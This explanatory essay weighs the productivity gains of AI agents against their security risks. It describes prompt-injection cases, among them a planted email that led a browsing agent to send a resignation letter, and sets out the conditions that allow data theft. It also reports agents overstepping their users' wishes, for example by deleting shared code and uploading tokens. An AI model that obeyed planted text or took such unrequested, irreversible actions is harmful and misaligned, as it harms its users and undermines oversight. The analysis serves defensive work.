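# Productivity against security in deploying capable but insecure AI agents

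## What makes an agent both useful and insecure

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps through software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot answers with text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent given a goal, such as finding a free hour for six colleagues and inviting them, does the searching, clicking and sending itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent in OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which views pages, clicks and types just as the user would. Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands and edits files for programmers.

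An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's goal and a list of available tools ("search the mailbox", "run this command"). The model outputs a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished. Some agents start on a trigger, such as a change in a system they monitor, and some create other agents to handle parts of the job, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most of the security problem arises because a stranger's email, once an agent has opened it, sits in the same text as the user's instructions.

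### Access does the work and carries the risk

Authority exposure is the data, systems and rights to act that an organisation has given a deployed agent. In an office, this may mean a mailbox, a calendar, the shared drive and the right to send messages in an employee's name. In a software team, it may mean the source code, the keys to cloud services and a connection to the live database that customers depend on. Personal agents can need even more. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), OpenClaw needs the user's files, passwords, browser history and cookies to work as designed.

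*Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, attributes both the productivity and the risk of agents to their access. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it may have an interest in emphasizing dangers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, made much the same point to the journalist Sharon Goldman for *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026), saying that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

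The usual way to limit authority exposure is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. In Unit 42's example, an agent that reads email to prepare its user for meetings needs a tool for reading mail but not one for writing it. Organisations often grant more access than this when they design an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

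A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, so a bad command damages only what is inside. An approval prompt asks a person to permit an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who click "approve" all day stop looking at what they approve. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

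### Attack and accident

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text from an outsider while working and obeys it as if it came from the user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he imagines a friendly email asking his own assistant to forward his password reset messages to the sender and then delete them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a real case from OpenAI's own testing, in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent came across the email while working on an out-of-office reply the user had requested, and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

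The attacker in such a case doesn't need to break into anything, because "the agent already has the permissions it needs," as a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The attacker only has to get the agent to use those permissions, and can do so by planting text in a web page, a shared document or the description of a tool that the agent has loaded.

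Agents can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarises similar cases from software development, described by Anthropic, in which agents assumed their users wanted more than they did. The agents deleted branches of shared code, uploaded an access token to a computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database.

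Observers disagree about whether prompt injection or accidental damage is the greater danger. Willison wrote in August 2026 that injection worries him more. Unit 42 suspects that trusted users who cause harm by accident may turn out to be the larger problem, because agents do not behave the same way every time. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A filter that looks for planted instructions does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake, but removing the agent's permission to delete folders prevents both accidental deletions and those an attacker requests.

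### Why no update closes the hole

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a security fault that programmers have learned to repair. In SQL injection, a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database treats that text only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an older example from the telephone network, where control tones once travelled on the same channel as the voice and callers could forge them. The telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. The paper concludes that in every case engineers have solved, changing the system's structure worked better than trying to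 detect attacks.

A language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. Developers can mark outside text, train the model to give it less weight, and add a filter that searches for known tricks. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but an attacker can still phrase the same request in endless ways.

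Lowering an attack's odds of success helps less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If a filter caught 95% of attacks and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty different emails would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, and a filter that stops one wording will probably stop similar ones. But it shows why Willison calls 95% a failing grade in security.

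Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm retrained small models on large collections of successful attacks, as Help Net Security reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). In three of their four set-ups, the larger collection produced the weaker defence, apparently because it held thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Their own improved method did much better, with off-the-shelf attacks succeeding in less than half a percent of attempts on a standard test. But attackers who kept rewriting for around 250 tries broke into up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks as known weak spots, so the 10% does not estimate the risk in ordinary use. A wider review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that published defences only partly reduce risk.

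A better model may not end the problem. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in designs that process trusted and untrusted text together without an enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out prevention in other designs. But a new design might not remove a difficulty that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true, and an agent that disregards all such claims will also disregard genuine approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, in what they call an informal argument, that any fixed rule strict enough to stop every attack of this sort will also block some honest requests. OpenAI, which would gain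 from being able to promise a cure, told its users that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

An agent is insecure if someone who wants it to fail can make it fail. This differs from unreliability, which means getting a share of ordinary jobs wrong, a share that a firm can estimate by checking a sample of past work. An insecure agent may file 999 of 1,000 ordinary invoices correctly and still follow instructions in an invoice written by a thief, and checking the thousand would not reveal this. Unlike a phone flaw that a patch can fix, the weakness can remain after an update. OpenAI trained a later version of Atlas against attacks like the resignation letter, which makes those attacks harder but does not remove the underlying weakness.

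### Three conditions for data theft

If the model cannot reliably refuse, the safer course is to arrange matters so that its obedience does little damage. Willison offers the best-known rule for doing so. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control;
- a way to send data out.

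The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. Without private data there is nothing worth taking, without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the agent, and without a way out the data cannot leave. The last condition is easy to overlook because an agent can leak data through a web address it opens, an image it loads or a link it offers the user. When researchers have reported such attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, Slack and others, the vendors have usually responded by blocking the way out. This protects the product as sold, but not a customer who then connects a mail tool from one supplier to a file tool from another. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that practitioners' working assumption is that no model behaviour makes an agent safe once it has all three.

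The rule covers the theft of data. It does not cover an agent that deletes records or pays the wrong person.

### An assistant that handles invoices

A hypothetical company lets an agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, looks up contracts and earlier correspondence, writes to suppliers, updates their bank details and releases payments. The example is based on an Australian Signals Directorate scenario in which an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive access to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

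An attacker could, for example, hide text in an invoice telling the agent to send all current price agreements to an outside address "for the audit", or send a message claiming that a supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the new account. Even without an attacker, the agent may mistake a reminder for a new invoice and pay twice. The table shows the agent with one permission removed at a time.

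| Permission removed | Attack that ends | What can still go wrong | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from unlisted senders | A stranger's planted instructions | The same text from a listed supplier's hijacked account | Invoices from new suppliers wait until staff register them |
| Reading contracts and old correspondence | Theft of those files | Payment to a thief's account | Checking invoices against agreed prices |
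| Sending mail, or anything else, outside the company | Theft of the price agreements | Payment to a thief's account | Chasing missing order numbers and answering suppliers' questions |
| Changing bank details | Redirecting a genuine supplier's payments | Theft of files, double payment | Staff confirm and enter each change |
| Releasing payments | Theft of money on the agent's word alone | Theft of files, a bad payment that a tired clerk approves | A person releases every batch |

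No single change in the table makes the agent safe. Cutting off outgoing mail breaks Willison's combination, but the thief with the false bank details still gets paid. Taking away the agent's right to release payments is the only change that stops the accidental double payment, and only if the clerk notices it.

Filtering out requests from strangers would not work either, since an invoice is itself an outsider's request for money. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may submit an invoice and ask when the company will pay it, but may not read other suppliers' contracts or release funds. Under this rule, the part of the system that reads the mail could do little more than copy each invoice into a queue for a person or a conventional program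 to check and pay. That would save typing, but not the checking and correspondence that were probably the reason for wanting an agent.

Official advice leans towards giving up the productivity gain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. David C adds that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. Unit 42 expects firms to ask instead how few controls they can apply without spoiling the return on their investment. The company with the invoices still has to decide, for each permission in the table, when the work gained is worth the exposure.

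## Productivity gains: what users report and what is measured

The company with the invoices needs to know how much work its agent would save. People answer this kind of question in four different ways, and they often quote one sort of figure as if it were another:

- perceived saving, the time users think an agent has saved them;
- task time, how long a given job takes with the agent and without it;
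- output, the amount of work people turn out, such as invoices processed or code submitted;
- results, what the organisation gets from that output, such as products released, customers won or profit earned.

Users' reports of time saved can differ from measured savings, and neither necessarily means higher output or profit. For example, clerks may feel that an agent has halved the time they spend on an invoice when timing them shows a saving of a fifth. They may still process the same number of invoices, because suppliers decide how many arrive. The company profits only if it finds a use for the time saved.

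Reported gains come from asking people, while measured gains come from experiments or records. Perceived savings are always reported, but figures about results can be too, as when a manager estimates in a survey that AI has raised profits. A profit figure is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than a figure for minutes saved. Most of the measured evidence concerns programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools log almost everything they do.

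### Two experiments with programmers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its first experiment on productivity used tools from early 2025, which are old by the standards of the field. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list real jobs to do on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. For each of the 246 jobs, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent can change files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

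Fixing the list of jobs before the coin toss guards against a common error. AI can make code wordier, and it can lead people to split one piece of work into several, so a count of lines or submissions can rise although nobody has achieved more. With the jobs fixed, the researchers could compare times directly:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI barred) − 1

Before they began, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

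The slowdown does not generalise far. The sixteen participants knew their code intimately and worked on large projects with strict standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well help in other settings and that later models might help in this one. The finding about perception has held up better. Skilled people who had just done the work misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

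METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because the rules would bar them from using it for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

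Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take a day without AI. AI would cut the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by 80%, an average saving of 20%. If she keeps those two out of the experiment, it records a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. The estimate is also uncertain because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some of the busiest people, and because programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

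The refusals are evidence of how much time the programmers think AI saves them, since few people turn down paid work to keep a tool they consider useless. But METR's first experiment had shown that such beliefs can be far from accurate.

### What users and laboratories report

Reported gains are much larger than these. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times faster. METR also asked, in several wordings, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

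The difference arises partly because people take on more tasks when agents make those tasks quicker. A researcher may use an agent to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of days and report a large gain in speed, but she gains little value if the project hardly needed the display. METR had expected speed to overstate value for this reason.

Even the figures for value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the sample may over-represent people with strong feelings about AI.

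Laboratories also publish figures about their own staff, all self-reported. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they put their productivity gain at 50%, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Those engineers know the tools unusually well, but they work for the company that sells them, and the survey had no comparison group working without AI. Anthropic also reported a rise in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that such a count measures output volume, not productivity in the strict sense. Some laboratory surveys are also very small. According to METR, Anthropic's safety documents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on fewer than 20 respondents each.

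Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of what agents did. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined the work of seven METR technical staff and estimated a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13 on the jobs they did with Claude Code. Its author treats the result as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. People choose which jobs to give an agent, so a tenfold saving on those jobs does not mean a tenfold gain in overall productivity.

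### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

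The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things at the company changed over the same months, so this increase alone doesn't show that AI doubled anyone's output. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a new user's output rose by 30% while the comparison group's rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10).

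On this basis, the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Two alternative techniques, which compare each user only with people who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers argue that these techniques understate an effect that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

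The records suggest that the increase in pull requests did not come from developers splitting their work to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added new features roughly doubled per developer. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

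Conditions were close to ideal because the company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted and had many new projects. According to the study, the company's gain is better read as an upper bound than as an industry average. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first experiment, where the programmers were working on mature projects.

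Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Spread over 44.3 pull requests, $856 is still only about $19 each, which is little compared with a programmer's wages. The time people had to spend checking the code was a larger burden.

He and colleagues also cite two studies with smaller effects. Microsoft engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most heavily, and a public-sector study found no significant change. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the dataset for a paper by Daniotti and colleagues in *Science*, covers more than 30 million code contributions from 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States, but that the spread of AI has raised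 the volume of contributions by only 3.6%.

### From code to releases, customers and profit

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the gain beyond pull requests, which customers do not buy. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because a developer who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately.

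The study looked at three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code while a developer types, a supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent takes on a whole task and returns a pull request. The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software prepared for users.

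| Tool | Lines of code changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agent | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agent | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not estimated |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting all three leads to about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These are averages, and results varied by product. Among supervised agents, Claude Code was associated with 29% more releases, while the estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent were close to zero. This difference may be because Claude Code's early users were more expert.

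People often adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to a paid GitHub subscription with no AI features and found no lasting effect on commits. For Docker, a packaging tool that may itself help programmers, they found a 23% increase. A burst of activity could explain part of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

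Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new applications rose overall, with sharp growth in the Apple and Chrome stores and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share had hardly any users. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even with ten users.

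The only evidence on profit comes from surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June by McKinsey, a consultancy that has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of large companies (revenue above $1 billion) expanding their use of agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27% to 40%.

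The 37% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against real gains. It is based on what respondents believe about their employers' accounts, and it counts a company with a tiny gain the same as one with a huge gain, so the share could stay flat while the gains grew. There is little sign of that, because the share of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and call its impact significant also stayed at about 6%. Competition could also hide a real gain if companies whose costs fall have to lower their prices. Some savings come from avoided purchases. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house.

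### Office work outside programming

There is less measured evidence about agents in ordinary office work. Demirer and colleagues report that studies of AI in customer support, law, consulting and writing have mostly found productivity gains of 15% to 50%, though most of those studies tested chatbots or other early tools. They also report that less experienced workers gained most in writing and customer support, and that people performed worse when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

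A chatbot can draft a reply without permission to send it. If a clerk can get a 15% gain by pasting text into a chatbot, the case for giving an agent access to the mailbox and the payment system depends on how much the agent adds to that 15%. Studies of chatbots cannot measure that additional gain.

Among McKinsey respondents whose organisations use AI in the department concerned, 41% said it had cut costs in supply chain management, 38% in service operations and about a third in software engineering. Most of those who reported a cut put it at 10% or less. These are again managers' estimates, and they cover every kind of AI. Expectations about staffing offer a check on such estimates because they can be compared with later results. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. About half that share reported an actual reduction in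 2026.

Suppose the invoice company receives 1,000 invoices a month, and a clerk spends six minutes reading and typing each one and four minutes checking it. An agent takes over the reading and typing, but the clerk needs two more minutes to check what it entered. Each invoice now takes six minutes of a clerk's time instead of ten, which frees about 67 hours a month. The company still has only 1,000 invoices to process, so it gains financially only if it uses those hours to cut overtime, avoid a new hire or give the clerks other useful work. Otherwise the clerks have less to do, and the only change in the company's accounts is the cost of the agent's subscription.

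### Why gains shrink on the way

In programming, the bottleneck is usually human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1 times while reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to go from their first review to the merge than other code of similar size by the same author.

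Public projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanishes when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Similar contributors had a rate of about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents, so their work was already reviewed less often. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI were closed without explicit review.

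When a company speeds up by reviewing agents' work less, part of its productivity gain comes from weakening a security control. Reviewers are among the few people in a position to notice that an agent has deleted a safety check or followed instructions planted in a file. The number of merged pull requests reflects the faster output but not the reduced review.

Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with a model from economics in which production runs in stages and the weakest stage limits the rest. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the output of that next stage grows by a factor of

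[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming work, as opposed to human effort, in the next stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that more code mostly cannot make up for a lack of human review. If θ is one half (a value chosen only for illustration), a 2.8-fold increase in code raises the next stage's output by a factor of 1.24. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by a factor of only 1.26, so beyond a certain point, writing code faster gains almost nothing until reviewing and releasing it get faster too.

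Having to redo work can also reduce the gains, but the evidence conflicts. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, collected records from 22,000 developers. According to *Vibe Coding*, these records show that individual gains persisted to May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains. He et al. found no such deterioration. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and a fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written pull request within two weeks. But their measures would miss faults that surface as service failures or take months to appear, and they do not rule out lasting damage to code quality. Faros AI's measures include incidents, but the company has a commercial interest in reporting problems that worry managers.

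The rest of the shortfall comes from output that nobody wanted, such as the applications without users and the display the researcher did not need. When work takes less effort, people do more of it, starting with tasks that were not worth doing before.

### From "users report large gains" to "the organisation should adopt"

Managers who favour adoption often reason roughly as follows:

1. Users report that agents save them a great deal of time.
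2. So agents do save them a great deal of time.
3. So people get more work done.
4. So the organisation gets more of what it wants.
5. What it gains is worth more than the agents cost.
6. So the organisation should adopt them.

In METR's first experiment, the time savings that programmers reported were not real. Later evidence makes it likely that many programmers now save time, but nobody has a reliable rate for converting reported hours saved into measured ones. Widespread use does not prove that AI saves time, because some developers have little choice about using it. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers said in 2026 that they used AI every day. He and colleagues also report that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. An organisation that wants a better number can run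 its own trial by listing jobs in advance, randomly choosing which ones get the agent, and recording the time until a colleague accepts the result.

Saving time increases output only if people use that time to do more work. Employees at the company with the doubling target evidently did, but those in an invoice department cannot, because the amount of work there is fixed.

Most of the measured loss in productivity gains occurs between producing more work and getting better results, and a company can estimate its own loss by finding its slowest stage. A firm may keep most of the gain if it has a long list of useful features to build, reviewers with spare time and customers impatient for the results. If staff already struggle to check what they produce, the extra output will add to the backlog of unchecked work.

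Showing that the gain exceeds the cost requires counting all the costs. Fees are the easiest to see, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs such as fees had limited their use of AI. Reviewers' time is harder to see because it appears in the accounts as ordinary salaries. None of the productivity estimates above subtracts an expected loss from prompt injection or accidental damage, so a developer counted as 46% more productive in April would keep that figure even if their agent leaked a customer database in December.

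People who expect more from agents have two good replies to the disappointing figures. The first is that early studies tested weaker models. METR's first experiment used models that are now several generations old, and its later results moved towards a speedup. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, and found that its effect on their commits rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The second is that better models could ease the bottleneck, by writing code that needs less review or by taking over later stages. But stronger tools have not yet closed the gap between code and releases. In the table above, supervised agents beat autocomplete at every stage, but their gain still shrinks from 741% more lines to 20% more releases. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and laboratories have released stronger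 models since.

The other reply is that organisations need time to rearrange their work. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, companies invested heavily in computers, but productivity rose only where they also changed their procedures and trained their staff. He and colleagues see the same pattern in their case, where developers reached a doubling only after about nine months of using AI. But this reply can be used to excuse any result, so a manager who relies on it should say in advance which figure ought to improve, and by when.

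The two replies also have different implications for a company deciding when to start. If developers gain by accumulating practice, as He and colleagues suspect, the company misses some of that gain with every month it waits. If better models bring most of the gain, as Demirer and colleagues believe, a company that starts late can get much of it immediately. Neither study settles which explanation is right. He and colleagues could not separate practice from progress in the models, and an invented release date they tested showed as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues rely on the timing of the rise, but the early users they followed also had months more practice by then.

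The average result across companies is a poor guide to what a careful adopter would gain from agents, because it combines companies that reorganised their work with companies that only bought subscriptions. Sceptics are therefore wrong to conclude from most companies' lack of profit that agents are not worth having. A firm with plenty of new code and spare reviewers has better reasons for optimism than the 37% figure suggests.

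Even a gain that passes all these tests does not measure the benefit of giving an agent more authority, because the studies compare people who use AI with people who do not. For the company with the invoices, an agent that reads invoices and fills in forms may save most of the 67 hours. Letting the agent release payments as well might save another three or four hours a month, and those few hours are the only benefit to weigh against the added risk of paying a thief.

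## What security controls cost in useful work

If the invoice company bars its agent from releasing payments, a clerk spends three or four more hours a month releasing them, time that could have gone to other work. Controls can also reduce useful work by ruling out certain tasks, keeping people waiting, needing staff to maintain them, or blocking harmless actions by mistake.

An organisation faces a trade-off when it can get more security only by giving up useful work. It has slack when it could get more security with almost no loss of work but hasn't made the change. Suppose the person who set up the invoice agent gave it access to the company's whole drive, including the personnel files. Removing its access to those files takes a minute and delays no invoices, so the company has slack. Once the agent has only the access it uses, the company faces a trade-off, because taking away the agent's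 right to release payments would add hours of work.

Let W be the useful work that a set-up produces in a month, and L the loss the company should expect from attacks and accidents. A set-up has slack if the company could switch to another that lowers L without lowering W more than trivially. The set-ups without slack form a frontier, and a company has to choose between work and security only on that frontier. Better models and designs can push the frontier outward, but a company with slack can improve without waiting for them.

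In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks an agent's actions in place of a person. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, or about 810 fewer needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic chose to use both stages, though a bank might reasonably use only the first.

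### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can in principle stop any harmful action, whether an attacker or a mistake caused it, but it takes the user's attention and the agent has to wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier count, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless. How much protection the prompts give depends on what share of the dangerous requests users refuse, which can't be worked out from the overall approval rate.

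Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

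To estimate the reviewing time these rates imply, suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes ten seconds. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands must answer about 7,350 prompts to stop one, which takes around 20 hours. A reviewer who refuses 5% must answer 20,000 prompts, which takes about 56 hours. Reviewers have little reason to read closely, because "yes" has been the right answer nearly every time and reading every command slows the work down.

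The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a programmer with a live database at stake. Anthropic, which sells the product that did better, also has an interest in the result. It reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. If both findings hold up, switching to auto mode would make many users who rely on prompts both safer and faster.

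When Anthropic introduced the classifier, it acknowledged that the change was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures favour auto mode, but they are hard to interpret because a model did the grading and flagged sessions are not a sample of ordinary use.

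Prompts may work better when they are rare and each one covers something that matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The invoice company could likewise ask a clerk to confirm each change of bank details, perhaps ten a month, instead of each of 1,000 invoices.

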